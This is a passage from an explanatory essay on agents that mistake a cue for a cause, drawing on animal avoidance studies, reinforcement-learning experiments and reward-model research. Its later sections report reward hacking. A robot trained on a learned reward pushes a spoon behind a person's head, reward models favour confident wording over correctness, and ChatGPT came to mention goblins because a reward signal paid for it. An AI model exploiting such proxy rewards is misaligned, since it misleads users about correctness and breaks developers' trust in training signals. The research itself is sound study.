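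The actor-critic model, a standard design in reinforcement learning, keeps Mowrer's two stages and also explains the dogs' behavior. The critic learns the value of each situation and the actor learns which actions to prefer, both from the surprises that drive temporal-difference learning. *Safety out of control*, a review of dopamine and defensive behavior, maps the critic's learning of negative values onto fear conditioning. Once the warning has a very negative value, escaping it is reinforcing in itself, because the escape produces a pleasant surprise that strengthens the action.

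In the warning-sound game, suppose the agent has so far always waited, so that the alarm is worth −10 and the quiet screen 0. The first time it raises the shield, it loses 3 points and reaches a safe screen, and the surprise is:

−3 + 0 − (−10) = +7

Muting appears to gain 10 points, much as it did for the Q-learner, so the actor becomes even more likely to mute. The attack then produces a prediction error of −10, but at step 2, where the agent makes no choice that the error could correct.

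The model can show why avoidance persists if we remove the mute button and let the agent learn to raise its shield at every alarm. The value of the alarm rises from −10 to −3. Raising the shield then produces a surprise of −3 + 0 − (−3) = 0, and the agent stops learning. If the attacks now end, raising the shield still loses 3 points, as the critic predicts, so the agent keeps doing it even though waiting would lose nothing. If raising the shield lost no points, the value of the alarm would rise to 0, and the agent would keep using the shield even though nothing in the model would still correspond to fear. The dogs' behavior fits this pattern.

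Martin Seligman and James Johnston explained the dogs' behavior differently in the 1970s. In their cognitive theory, the animal expects a shock if it does not respond and expects none if it does. Since it always responds, it never learns that not responding no longer brings a shock. Both explanations predict that blocking the response will reduce later avoidance, because the animal then discovers that no shock is coming, and Krypotos and colleagues report that it does. *Absence of "Warm-Up" during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* describes actor-critic models as combining aspects of two-factor and expectancy theories.

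Researchers can better tell the theories apart by changing how bad the shock is. *Safety out of control* describes experiments in which researchers paired the shock with morphine or amphetamine, both of which can dull pain. Afterwards, the rats avoided the shock less. Making the shock milder should not directly change a stored value for the warning, so the rats seem to have been responding to more than that value. The review presents such results as evidence of model-based learning, in which an animal learns what leads to what and uses that to plan. Model-free learning stores values without a record of the outcomes behind them. The old dispute probably has no single answer, since an animal may act on the stored value of the warning under some conditions and on the expected shock under others.

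### Do rats treat a tone as a cause?

In these experiments, the animal did not cause the warning. Polack, McConnell and Miller (2012), in *Associative foundation of causal learning in rats*, gave rats a lever that made a tone, then made the tone predict something unpleasant to test whether the rats would press the lever less.

The main experiment used 60 rats and took 11 days. For the first six days, the rats learned to press a lever for water. On day 7, in a different chamber, each rat pressed the lever ten times. Each press produced a two-second tone and no water, and the experimenters then withdrew the lever. On day 8, with the lever still absent, half of the rats heard two tones, each immediately before five seconds of loud clicks. The other half heard the same tones and clicks several minutes apart.

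The controls took place on days 9 and 10. A third of the rats in each half heard the clicks 24 times by themselves, a procedure called devaluation, to make the clicks less unpleasant. Another third heard the tone 60 times by itself, a procedure called extinction, which weakens what an animal has learned about a cue. The rest spent the same time in the chamber without these sounds. This made six groups of ten rats. On day 11 the lever returned for four minutes, and pressing it produced nothing.

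| Treatment on days 9 and 10 | What the treatment should weaken | Did rats that heard the tone paired with clicks press less than the unpaired rats? |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber only | Nothing | Yes |
| Clicks alone (devaluation) | The unpleasantness of the clicks | No reliable difference |
| Tone alone (extinction) | The link from tone to clicks | No reliable difference |

The two controls rule out simpler explanations. If the tone had become unpleasant in its own right, the rats should have kept avoiding it after the clicks had become harmless. If they had linked the lever directly to the clicks, hearing the tone alone should have made no difference. Polack and colleagues conclude that the rats used a chain, from lever to tone to clicks, and that weakening either the tone's link to the clicks or the clicks' unpleasantness removed the chain's effect. A second experiment, with 72 more rats,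 confirmed that the treatments worked as intended. Loud clicks stopped the rats from pressing altogether, but no longer did so after 24 exposures. The tone no longer suppressed pressing after it had been played 60 times by itself.

The rats might have pressed less just because they were afraid. Reaching for the lever could have reminded them of the tone and then the clicks, and a frightened rat tends to freeze. Polack and colleagues tried to rule this out with two further experiments, each starting with 48 rats. In one, they played a sound that the rats had learned meant no electric shock. It made rats that were afraid of a sound press the lever more, but had no reliable effect on rats whose lever had produced the tone that predicted clicks. In the other, they presented a flashing light together with the sound that preceded the clicks. An added cue often reduces what animals learn about the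 original one. The light largely stopped rats from avoiding the lever but did not reduce ordinary fear of the sound.

This opposite pattern makes freezing a less likely explanation, though the pattern depends partly on failures to find an effect. Polack and colleagues had expected the light to weaken ordinary fear at least a little, and suggest their test may not have been sensitive enough to detect this. They also urge caution about comparing the two kinds of training directly.

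It is harder to settle what the rats had learned. Polack and colleagues argue that people and animals try to change something only if they treat it as a cause. People don't ask a weather forecaster for sunshine, for example, because a forecast only predicts the weather. The rats pressed less, apparently to prevent the tone and therefore the clicks, and in that sense they treated the tone as a cause. But Polack and colleagues do not credit the rats with any special power of reasoning. They suggest that causal knowledge is probably "nothing more than action motivated by associations", and they agree with reviewers who thought it unhelpful to explain the data by causal learning.

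The same behavior can also be read as the mistake in the warning-sound example. On day 7, all the rats pressed the lever ten times and heard the tone without any clicks. On day 8, the experimenters' equipment played both sounds on a schedule, so the tone only predicted the clicks. On day 11, there were no clicks to prevent. If the rats pressed less to avoid the clicks, they were acting on a cue that had no effect on the outcome.

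These readings are compatible, because an animal can learn a causal relationship that does not exist. The rats' conclusion was also reasonable, since they had twice heard the tone come just before the clicks, had no lever to experiment with at the time, and lost little by pressing less when the lever no longer gave them water.

The devaluation result shows that the mistake does not depend on bootstrapping from one stored value to another. The rats' behavior followed how unpleasant the clicks currently were, which suggests that they were planning through the chain. An agent can plan correctly and still go wrong if it learns from observation that clicks follow tones, then assumes that they will also follow the tones it makes itself. In the notation of causal inference, it has used P(clicks | tone) in place of P(clicks | do(tone)). It could not learn that these differ by remembering more of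 the same observations. It would need to make the tone itself, after the clicks had started, and see whether they followed.

### People who can see the danger coming

Experiments on people more often resemble the shield than the mute button. *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, by Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues, describes an online game called "Planets and Pirates" in which players clicked on two planets for points. Each click had a 50% chance of earning 100 points. After two practice blocks, each click also had a 20% chance of bringing a spaceship. The ship from one planet always led to an attack that took 20% of the player's points, while the ship from the other planet was harmless.

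Players could protect themselves by clicking on the safe planet or, in half of the ship encounters, by activating a shield. The shield appeared three seconds after the ship did. Using it deducted 50 points and prevented any loss, but also blocked further earnings until the ship had gone. The shield was never worth using against the harmless ship, but it was worth using against the dangerous one whenever a player had more than 250 points, ignoring the lost earnings.

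The researchers analyzed data from 135 psychology students, after excluding another 110 for answering the questions too quickly or slowly or for failing attention checks. They used a statistical procedure to group the 135 by how strongly they preferred the safe planet at the end. The 43 students in the punishment-sensitive group had moved their clicks to the safe planet, while the 92 in the insensitive group had not.

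Both groups disliked losing points about equally, and both rated the dangerous ship much lower than the harmless one. By the later blocks, they were about equally good at identifying which ship led to attacks. But only the sensitive group used the shield reliably more often against the dangerous ship. The insensitive group used it about as often overall but did not reliably distinguish between the ships, and on average made no significant gain in points once the attacks had begun.

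The insensitive players mainly lacked knowledge of what their own clicks did, and often could not say which planet brought which ship. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues found that players' beliefs about which planet caused attacks closely matched the result of combining their beliefs about which planet brought which ship with their beliefs about which ship attacked. The insensitive players were therefore reasoning fairly consistently from wrong beliefs about the game. This explains why they kept clicking on the dangerous planet, but not why they wasted shields on a ship they knew was harmless. Across all players, knowing which ship attacked accounted for only about 8% of the variation in how selectively they used the shield.

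This failure differs from the one in the warning-sound example. These players had learned what the signal predicted but did not use it well. The game also gave them no way to hide the ship without affecting the attack. Clicking less on the dangerous planet made both the ship and the attack rarer, so avoiding the cue was a good policy.

Sheynin, Moustafa and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the role of reward and punishment sensitivity in avoidance behavior*, simulated players of another spaceship game. The player earns a point for each enemy ship destroyed. Every 20 seconds, a colored rectangle appears at the top of the screen for five seconds. One color signals a bomb, which takes up to 30 points over the next five seconds, and the other signals nothing. The player can move to a safe area but cannot shoot from there, and is not told that it is safe. In the original study of 95 young adults,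 nearly all learned to hide once the bomb had appeared, and most also learned to hide during the warning and so lose no points.

The simulated player was an actor-critic agent that chose between fighting and hiding three times a second. It could observe the colored signals, the bomb and its own position. Like the human players, it soon learned to hide from the bomb, more gradually learned to hide at the warning, and seldom hid at the harmless color. It learned this without any representation of what causes the bomb. The warning stayed on when the agent hid, but the agent could learn that the safe area was better during the warning because it could tell the safe area from the open screen. Similarly, the agent in the warning-sound game can observe that its shield is up.

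Sheynin and colleagues also used the model to explain differences between people. In the original study, women tended to hide for more of the warning period than men, and people with an inhibited temperament hid on more trials. In the model, making punishment matter more relative to reward mainly made the agent hide for longer. Making both matter more, in the same proportion, mainly made it hide more often. The researchers chose each simulated group's settings to reproduce these patterns, so the fit shows that the explanation is possible but doesn't rule out others.

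A later version of the game, reported in *Acquisition and Extinction of Human Avoidance Behavior*, showed some players two lights in the corners of the screen during safe periods. When the bombs stopped coming, these players stopped hiding at the warning more readily than players who had not seen the lights. The model reproduced this as well, with the lights strengthening the tendency to go out and shoot, which competes with hiding. Safety cues can evidently help people stop defending themselves when they no longer need to, as well as encourage them to start.

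The agent and the human players learned to use a warning to protect themselves. But they couldn't tamper with the warning rectangle, so this game can't show what they would do if they could turn the warning off.

### Withdrawing whatever it achieves

Some reactions to a warning are Pavlovian responses, which a cue triggers because of what it predicts, whether or not they do any good. The psychologist Robert Bolles argued that frightened animals fall back on a few built-in defenses, such as fleeing, freezing and fighting. This helps explain why rats take much longer to learn to avoid a shock by moving their tails than by running.

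Krypotos and colleagues found a similar tendency in people. Participants first saw pictures of one shape before electric shocks and of another shape without them. The experimenters then removed the electrodes and gave participants a reaction-time task in which they made symbolic movements toward or away from the shapes. They were faster to avoid the shape that had come before shocks and approach the other one than to do the reverse. Their movements could not prevent a shock, because none was possible, and did not remove the picture any sooner.

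Such responses can even do harm. *Safety out of control* describes an experiment on squirrel monkeys that tended to pull on their leashes after a shock. Pulling made the next shock come sooner, but the monkeys apparently could not stop.

Flinching from an alarm therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a person has mistaken it for the cause of the danger, because a reflex has no purpose. But a reflex can look the same as a deliberate attempt to avoid the danger, which is why Polack and colleagues took such care to exclude freezing. Changing what the response achieves can help distinguish the two. Purposeful avoidance should fade once the animal learns that it doesn't work, while a reflex may continue.

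Reflexive withdrawal may also be useful, particularly for an animal that is still learning. Mahajan and colleagues, in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, point out that ordinary reinforcement learning adds rewards and punishments together, so a large gain later can make up for early injuries, but an animal that dies exploring never gets that gain. They gave simulated agents a separate fear system that learned only about punishment and pushed them to withdraw. A weight between 0 and 1 set how much this system influenced each choice, and ordinary learning about actions determined the rest.

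The agents had to find a goal in a grid that contained painful squares. With the fear system's weight fixed at 0.5, they suffered less pain than agents without it but needed more steps to reach the goal. At 0.9 they did badly on both measures, because they were so cautious that they took a very long time to find the goal. Mahajan and colleagues then let the weight depend on how surprising recent outcomes had been, so that the agent was cautious at first and relaxed as the grid became predictable. These agents were almost as safe as those with the weight fixed at 0.5, and reached the goal in fewer steps. Their weight settled at 0.42 rather than 0 because 10% of their moves still went wrong.

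Too much fear also stopped agents from learning about good options. In a T-shaped maze, the larger of two rewards lay beyond a patch of painful squares but was still slightly better overall. Agents without the fear system chose the two rewards about equally often, but strongly fearful agents seldom went far enough to learn the value of the larger one.

The researchers also had people in virtual reality choose whether to approach or withdraw from objects that could give them a mild electric shock. The model with a flexible weight best explained their choices and reaction times. Mahajan and colleagues present this as a basic test of the idea, so it is stronger evidence that fear can vary with uncertainty than that people use this particular formula.

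In the warning-sound game, whether such a bias helped or hurt the agent would depend on which action counted as withdrawal. An agent with a built-in tendency to take cover at loud noises would raise the shield from the first alarm, before it had lost any points to an attack. If its tendency were instead to silence loud noises, it would press mute and lose the full 10 points.

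## Which artificial agents have made this mistake?

The best evidence comes from Ashton, who trained two programs on the dog-and-barometer problem. One learned to press the button that sets the barometer to "high", as if a high reading would bring good weather. Other programs show only part of the error. Some depend on a cue but never try to change it. Others produce something that merely correlates with what people want, because a faulty reward reinforces it.

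### The dog that presses the barometer

Besides the barometer, the dog can see the current weather through a window. At each step it can wait, press the button, or go out with or without its coat. Ashton's rules include an optional penalty of 1 point for each step the dog stays indoors, and the paper's scores match the rules with this penalty applied.

Both programs came from a public software library. DQN, short for deep Q-network, is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. It is off-policy and learns from random samples of past steps, which it keeps in a replay memory. A2C, short for advantage actor-critic, is on-policy and learns only from the steps it has just taken. Ashton trained each program ten times with the pressure hidden, for 100,000 walks with DQN and 20,000 with A2C, and then measured its average reward over another 10,000 walks.

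In the first experiment, a coin toss set the pressure at each step. Under every policy worth considering, the dog goes out without a coat when the barometer reads high, so these policies differ only in what the dog does when the reading is low.

| What the dog does at a low reading | Average reward implied by the rules | Who learned it with pressure hidden | Average reward in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
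| Wait for a high reading | 4.12 | A2C, in 10 of 10 runs | 4.15 |
| Go out in the coat | 3.48 | Neither | – |
| Press the button, then go out without the coat | 2.06 | DQN, in 10 of 10 runs | 2.05 |

After a low reading, rain is likely, and going out in the coat earns 1.84 points on average. If the dog presses the button instead, it loses 1 point for the extra step. It then goes out without a coat when the chance of sun is only 50%, which earns nothing on average, so its average total is a loss of 1 point.

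DQN could learn the problem when it had the relevant information. When Ashton included the pressure in its observations, DQN found the best policy in all ten runs and averaged 5.39.

In the second experiment, the pressure had a 75% chance of staying the same from one step to the next. Waiting was less attractive because low pressure tended to last, and the view from the window became useful because the current weather now helped predict future pressure. A2C again found the best policy every time, which was to dress according to the barometer but wait a step if the reading was low and the sun was shining. Its average was 3.58.

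DQN averaged 0.87. In eight runs it learned the same policy as before, pressing the button at every low reading. In the other two it pressed unless the barometer and the window both indicated good weather. Pressing was worse than in the first experiment because bad weather was more likely to persist. By Ashton's probabilities, the chance of sun one step after a low reading was 34%, yet the dog usually went out without its coat.

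This meets the definition of the mistake, and the agent also gave up a better action. As far as Ashton knew in 2020, AI researchers had not explicitly identified this kind of failure before. Ashton suggested only one possible earlier example, a program that learned its own model of the game Doom and sometimes found strategies that worked in the model but failed in the real game. That may be a different problem, since a model can be wrong in ways that have nothing to do with cues.

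### Why did one program press and the other not?

Ashton offers two related explanations. The replay memory stores each step without the action that came before it, so it mixes high readings that the dog produced itself with genuine ones. The good walks that follow genuine readings then make the button seem valuable. Off-policy learning might have the same effect, by crediting the button with rewards that the dog earned under policies that did not use it. A2C learns only from its current policy, which Ashton thinks may carry some information about what the dog has just done.

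The programs also differed in how many steps of reward they counted before relying on an estimate of later reward, and this may matter more. DQN in Stable-Baselines3 uses what a code comment calls a "1-step TD target", which means it relies on an estimate after one step. A2C by default collects five steps at a time and adds up their rewards before using an estimate, according to the library's documentation. The dog's walks usually ended within a step or two, so A2C evaluated the button mostly by the rewards from the walk that followed.

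Ashton did not vary the length of the returns, so the following calculation is an inference from the rules and from default settings in later versions of the library, and it ignores discounting. If the dog rarely presses the button, almost all high readings are genuine, and going out without a coat after one earns 5.12 points on average. A one-step learner values the button most highly, at 4.12 after subtracting the 1-point penalty. It values waiting at 3.62, because waiting brings a high reading only half the time, and the coat at 1.84.

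A2C would bootstrap from the high reading only when the press was the last of its five steps, which is about one press in five. The other four times, it would record the average loss of 1 point that follows. The average over all presses is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4.12, or about 0.02, well below the coat's 1.84. The length of the returns is therefore enough to explain why A2C left the button alone, even without considering on-policy learning.

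It does not fully explain why DQN kept pressing. If the dog presses at every low reading, it causes half of the high readings it acts on, and going out after a high reading earns only 2.56 on average. The button is then worth 1.56 to a one-step learner, slightly less than the coat. A program that learned only from recent walks should have given up the button at least some of the time, like the agent with the one-point shield, which never settles, but the dog was still pressing at the end of all ten runs.

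Something must have kept the estimated value of a high reading from falling, and the replay memory is a good candidate. In later versions of the library, the memory holds a million steps by default. Even 100,000 short walks wouldn't fill it, so DQN probably kept learning from walks it took before it began pressing the button habitually. Ashton may therefore be right about the memory, while short returns explain why DQN assigned a high value to pressing the button in the first place. Slow updates to the neural network could also have kept the value of a high reading up.

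This is easy to test because DQN in Stable-Baselines3 now has a setting for the number of steps in its returns, with a default of 1. If the number of steps explains the difference between DQN and A2C, raising DQN's to 5 should make the dog stop pressing, and cutting A2C's from 5 to 1 should make it start. Ashton suggests giving the programs previous observations and actions, or a recurrent network, and warns that A2C's success may be an artefact of this environment.

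### A maze exit that sounded like losing

In Labyrinth, one of the sound-only games in *Did You Hear That?*, the agent had to find its way out of a maze. It heard a sound whenever it bumped into a wall, and at every step the exit played a beacon that grew louder as the agent came closer.

The simpler of the two learning agents learned a single weight for each type of sound from its wins and losses. After 100 games on the first level, the weight was −0.24 for the sound of hitting a wall and −0.72 for the exit's beacon, so the agent rated the sound of the exit as three times as bad.

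The agent learned to treat the beacon, a constant background sound, as bad because it lost almost every game and the beacon played throughout. Collisions were less frequent, so the agent blamed them less. It never played a game without the beacon, so it couldn't estimate the chance of losing without it. The agent needed that estimate to work out the contingency between the beacon and losing, and so discover that the beacon was harmless.

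The other agent recorded how loud each sound was. Its weights for the beacon, on a scale where 1 is full volume, were as follows.

| Loudness of the beacon | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weight | −0.99 | −0.11 | −0.96 | −0.99 | +0.91 | +0.99 |

Apart from the odd value at 0.12, the pattern makes sense, because a faint beacon means the exit is far away and a loud one means it is near. The simpler agent had to give these situations one shared weight, which is a form of state aliasing. The agent that registered loudness could weight them separately, but its results were only modestly better. Neither agent could solve the maze consistently. In a version of Space Invaders, the agent that registered loudness won 49% of games, the simpler one won 37%, and an agent that moved at random won 32%.

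The weights matter more here than in an ordinary game because the agents never saw the score. Instead, the researchers averaged the weights of all the sounds playing at each moment. They rewarded the agent for any rise in this average from one step to the next, so its reward came directly from the sounds.

As a result, the simple agent is briefly rewarded for hitting a wall. The average is −0.72 when only the beacon is playing. When the agent hits a wall, it hears both sounds and the average rises to −0.48, so it earns a reward of 0.24 and loses it again a step later. *Did You Hear That?* predicts that with more time the agent would learn to avoid the walls, but at these weights it would have little incentive to do so.

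The agent that registers loudness has a much better incentive. Moving from a point where the beacon's loudness is 0.25 to one where it is 0.33 raises the average by about 1.9, so the agent should head for the exit. But it would earn the same reward by turning up a volume knob. Approaching the exit is a good way to make the beacon louder only because the maze has no such knob. For the same reason, neither agent could make the mistake in full. The experiment shows how a cue can get a badly wrong weight, and how a designer can turn a cue into the reward itself.

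### Habits that hold only on the usual path

Many other agents rely on a cue without trying to change it. In some of these cases, the agent's own routine makes the cue reliable. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding, because the policy is a common cause of what the agent observes at different times.

The main example is a small maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates which of two goals at the far end earns 1 point. The other goal loses 1 point, and every step loses 0.1. The agent always sees its location, but it sees the signal only at the start and has to remember it. Once it has learned to take the upper route on green and the lower route on purple, it no longer needs to remember the signal, because it can infer the color from its location.

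To test whether agents stop using the signal, the researchers trained them with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common on-policy method, and then put ice in the middle of the maze. The ice pushed agents from the upper route to the lower one or vice versa. The agents could have walked to the same positions in the original maze, so the correct goal had not changed. But they relied on their new location and could no longer choose the right goal.

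Suau and colleagues define the problem with the do-operator. Let Φ be the part of its observations that the agent still uses. The policy confounds Φ if, for some situation and action,

expected reward given Φ ≠ expected reward given do(Φ)

or if the same is true of what the agent observes next. With its usual policy, an agent that finds itself at the green goal always earns 1 point, since it goes there only after a green signal. An agent that someone places at the green goal earns 1 or loses 1, depending on the signal.

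The quiet screen in the warning-sound game works the same way. An agent that doesn't press the mute button is right to treat quiet as a sign of safety, but quiet would stop being a reliable sign once the agent started muting.

A second environment puts a key near the start of a corridor and a door at the end. The agent can't see whether it is carrying the key, but because it always picks the key up on the way, being far along the corridor comes to predict having the key. Suau and colleagues then started the agent near the door without the key. In a third environment, the observation contains everything relevant. The agent learns a route along the top row and stops using the number that shows which row it is in. A diversion then sends it to the bottom row.

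In all three, PPO's score in the altered environment rose at first during training, then fell once the agent had settled on one route. DQN kept performing at its best in both versions long after finding the optimal route. In the ice maze, it did so with a replay memory of 100,000 steps but not with one of 10,000, which soon contained almost nothing but the agent's most recent behavior.

These results are compatible with Ashton's, even though the off-policy program with the large memory is the one that succeeds here, because the two problems are different. The agents in the mazes had enough information to act correctly but learned to ignore some of it. A varied stock of old experience helped prevent this because it included cases where that information mattered. Ashton's dog never had the information it needed, because neither its observations nor its memory showed whether it had pressed the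 button. Mixing old and new experience cannot restore information that the program did not record. Off-policy learning is therefore not the general cause of such errors, and it does not reliably prevent them.

Suau and colleagues say they built their mazes to illustrate the theory and did not study how often the problem arises in realistic settings. They cite earlier reports of agents that relied on their own posture, the sequence of their previous actions or on-screen timers.

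### Pong players that watch the opponent

The Pong agent that missed the ball when researchers hid its opponent is part of a larger pattern. In the Atari version of Pong, the opponent is programmed to move down when the ball is below its paddle and up when the ball is above, so its height closely tracks the ball's. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) altered the game's memory so that the opponent stands still while the ball is travelling toward the agent. This should not make the game harder, because the opponent cannot touch the ball at that point.

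| Player | Score in ordinary Pong | Score when the opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA (a distributed actor-critic program) | 9 | 6 |
| PPO, with objects drawn on separate image layers | 19 | 17 |
| PPO, with a list of object positions | 19 | −20 |
| People with 10 to 15 minutes of practice | −15 | −12 |

Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21, so DQN and PPO went from winning almost every point to losing most of them. The best explanation is that they had used the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. Pictures of what the network responds to had not revealed this, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that used the ball correctly.

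The human players did not get worse when the opponent stood still, which supports the claim that the change does not in itself make the game harder. But the comparison needs some care, because the people played both versions poorly and their −12 is not far from the programs' −15. They had also practised for a few minutes, while the programs had trained on 200 million frames.

The three PPO agents in the table show that the learning method alone does not determine which cue an agent relies on. They differ in how they receive the screen image, and their scores in the altered game range from −20 to 17. Delfosse and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why IMPALA's score held up, including the way it corrects for old data, but they did not test these separately. IMPALA also had a lower score in the original game, so it had less room to drop.

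Agents also failed after many other changes that should have made games easier or left them much the same. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, DQN's score fell from 27 to 0 when all the cars stood still, while people's average rose from 18 to 36. In Boxing, changing the color of the agent's own figure lowered DQN's score from 92 to −2. These drops show that the agents depended on something they did not need, but they don't always show what it was. In Kangaroo, where a mother has to rescue her joey, agents got many of their points by punching enemies. When the researchers removed the enemies, DQN's score fell from 9,669 to 19, perhaps partly because it had lost its main source of points.

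### Two older cases: the coin and the brake light

The best-known example of an agent learning the wrong goal is probably an experiment with CoinRun, a platform game, that Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. According to *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024), the coin was always on the right during training, and agents could confuse running to the right with getting the coin.

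This case is slightly awkward to classify because the agent pursues something that only accompanies the reward, but running right did bring it to the coin during training. The policy becomes a mistake only when someone moves the coin. In the warning-sound game, muting never prevents damage, even during training, so an agent that mutes has evidence against its policy from the start and fails to use it.

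The other case comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions and receives no reward. De Haan and colleagues illustrated it in 2019 with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A program that learns from recordings of the driver can predict braking very well from the light, so it may ignore the pedestrian who made the driver brake. When it drives on its own, it brakes only if the light is on, but the light can't come on until it brakes.

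The light is an effect of braking, whereas the warning sound is an effect of the coming attack. Covering the light would make the program a better driver, even though it would have less information. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) cite the 2019 work for the finding that more information can make an imitator worse. They also cite a later explanation, which traces the problem to errors in the expert's actions that persist from one moment to the next.

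*Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up to the work on policy confounding, points out that the imitator, unlike the maze agent, plays no part in creating the misleading correlation, because the driver's behavior is already in the recordings.

### Rewards learned from people's choices

Designers often can't write down a reward for what they want. Instead they show people pairs of examples, ask which is better, and train a second program, the reward model, to predict the answers. The usual formula gives each example a score r and sets

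P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The agent then trains with the reward model's scores as its reward. If the reward model has learned to give high scores to a cue that merely accompanies what people like, training rewards the agent for producing the cue.

In the warning-sound game, suppose people compare recorded rounds from players who never mute. They prefer rounds without an attack, which are also the quiet rounds. A reward model that subtracted points for the sound would correctly rank every quiet round above every round with an alarm, even in new recordings. An agent trained on its scores would press mute and get a higher score for it. Muting would increase the agent's reward only because the reward model penalizes the sound instead of the attack, so the mistake comes from the agent and the reward model together, not from either alone.

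Tien and colleagues showed that this happens with simulated robots. They chose tasks with a known correct reward and used that reward, in place of human judges, to label more than 50,000 pairs of recorded attempts. They then trained a reward model on the labels. Finally, they trained one robot on the reward model and, for comparison, another on the correct reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success of the robot trained on the reward model | Success of the robot trained on the correct reward |
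|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with a jointed arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The feeding robot is the clearest example of the mistake. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so a smaller remaining distance meant a better attempt. The reward model learned to favor low values of the signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's, which keeps falling below zero after the spoon passes the mouth. The robot therefore moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head, going as far as it could in the direction that had predicted good attempts in the recordings.

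Poor training can't explain the failures, because the robots scored very well on the reward model they were trained on. On the feeding task, the robot trained on the reward model averaged 277 by that model's scoring, while the robot that fed people successfully averaged only 124. By the correct reward, their averages were −27 and 129, respectively.

In the reaching task, the arm learned to fold up and spin. Its observations included joint angles and speeds, which did not directly affect the correct reward but happened to correlate with it in the recordings. The robot did better as the researchers removed more of these measurements, but the reward model's accuracy on new pairs improved only slightly. Across their experiments, accuracy was a poor predictor of how the robot would behave. The new pairs came from the same kind of recordings as the old ones, so they contained hardly any spinning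 arms or spoons behind heads.

### Language models that learn to sound right

Companies train chatbots in much the same way, with reward models that score written answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five such models, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark. One test compared "The answer is …" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …". When the answer was wrong, all five models gave significantly higher scores to the version without doubt. When the test paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% if the correct answer expressed doubt.

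A confident tone presumably correlates with correct answers in the examples people judge, so it is a reasonable cue. But it does not make an answer correct, and a chatbot can use it whether or not its answer is correct. In this respect, the tone is like the barometer with the button.

Length is a similar cue, which developers have long known about. Fein and colleagues had a language model pad correct solutions to school mathematics problems from about 170 words to about 480. An older reward model picked the correct solution over a wrong one much more often when the correct one was padded. Several newer models picked the correct solution less often when it was padded, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the preference for long answers.

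Reward models only score answers. To see how training on those scores affects a chatbot, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small language model with one of the same reward models in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), subtracting points for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident. The model got fewer open-ended factual questions right, although its results on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

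Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the model had shifted from one cue to another. This is plausible, since the same reward model is known to favor confident answers. But a shorter answer leaves less room for expressing doubt and working things out, so some of the change might have resulted from the length alone.

They also prove a result that explains why such shifts are easy to miss. Developers usually check a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers, where a successful repair, a shift to another cue and an overcorrection can all produce identical scores, even if the developers know the true quality of every answer. The differences appear only in the answers that a model writes after training on the repaired scores. Lamparth and colleagues looked at 30 published repair methods and found that none had been published with the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart. Likewise,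 recorded rounds in which nobody mutes the alarm cannot show what an agent will do once it has the button, however many there are.

The same process occurred on a larger scale in a commercial product, OpenAI's chatbot, which began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced much of the increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, one reward signal had given higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures than to otherwise similar answers that did not.

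The habit spread to other personalities, probably because later training reused some of the model's own answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says that the company removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The goblins did little harm, but they are useful as evidence because the cue is easy to count, unlike unwarranted confidence.

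The table compares these cases. For the systems that learned from people's preferences, the third column shows what the reward was supposed to measure.

| Case | Cue | What really mattered | Did the agent act on the cue? | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN dog (Ashton) | Barometer reading | Air pressure | Yes, it pressed the button in all runs | An average of 2.05 instead of 4.15, and 0.87 instead of 3.58 when pressure persisted |
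| Simple maze agent (*Did You Hear That?*) | Exit's beacon | Reaching the exit | No, it only gave the sound a bad weight | It lost almost every game, though perhaps not only for this reason |
| PPO in the ice maze (Suau and colleagues) | Its own location | The signal at the start | No, it relied on it | It could not choose the right goal after slipping |
| DQN in Pong (Delfosse and colleagues) | Opponent's paddle | Position of the ball | No, it relied on it | Its score fell from 19 to −15 |
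| CoinRun | The right-hand side of the level | The coin | It ran there, which worked until the coin moved | It can miss a coin that lies elsewhere |
| Imitating driver | Brake light on the dashboard | The road ahead | No, it relied on it | It may not start to brake |
| Feeding robot (Tien and colleagues) | How far the spoon has moved past the face | Food reaching the mouth | Yes, because the reward model paid for it | 60% success instead of 99% |
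| Reward models (Fein and colleagues) | Confident tone | A correct answer | No, they only score answers | Accuracy fell by 22.6% when the right answer expressed doubt |
| Small language model (Lamparth and colleagues) | Confident tone | A correct answer | Probably, after a penalty on length | Fewer correct answers to open-ended questions |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Mentions of goblins and similar creatures | A good answer in a playful style | Yes, because a reward signal paid for it | Unwanted goblins, including in other personalities |

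## Does acting in the world already teach an agent what causes what?

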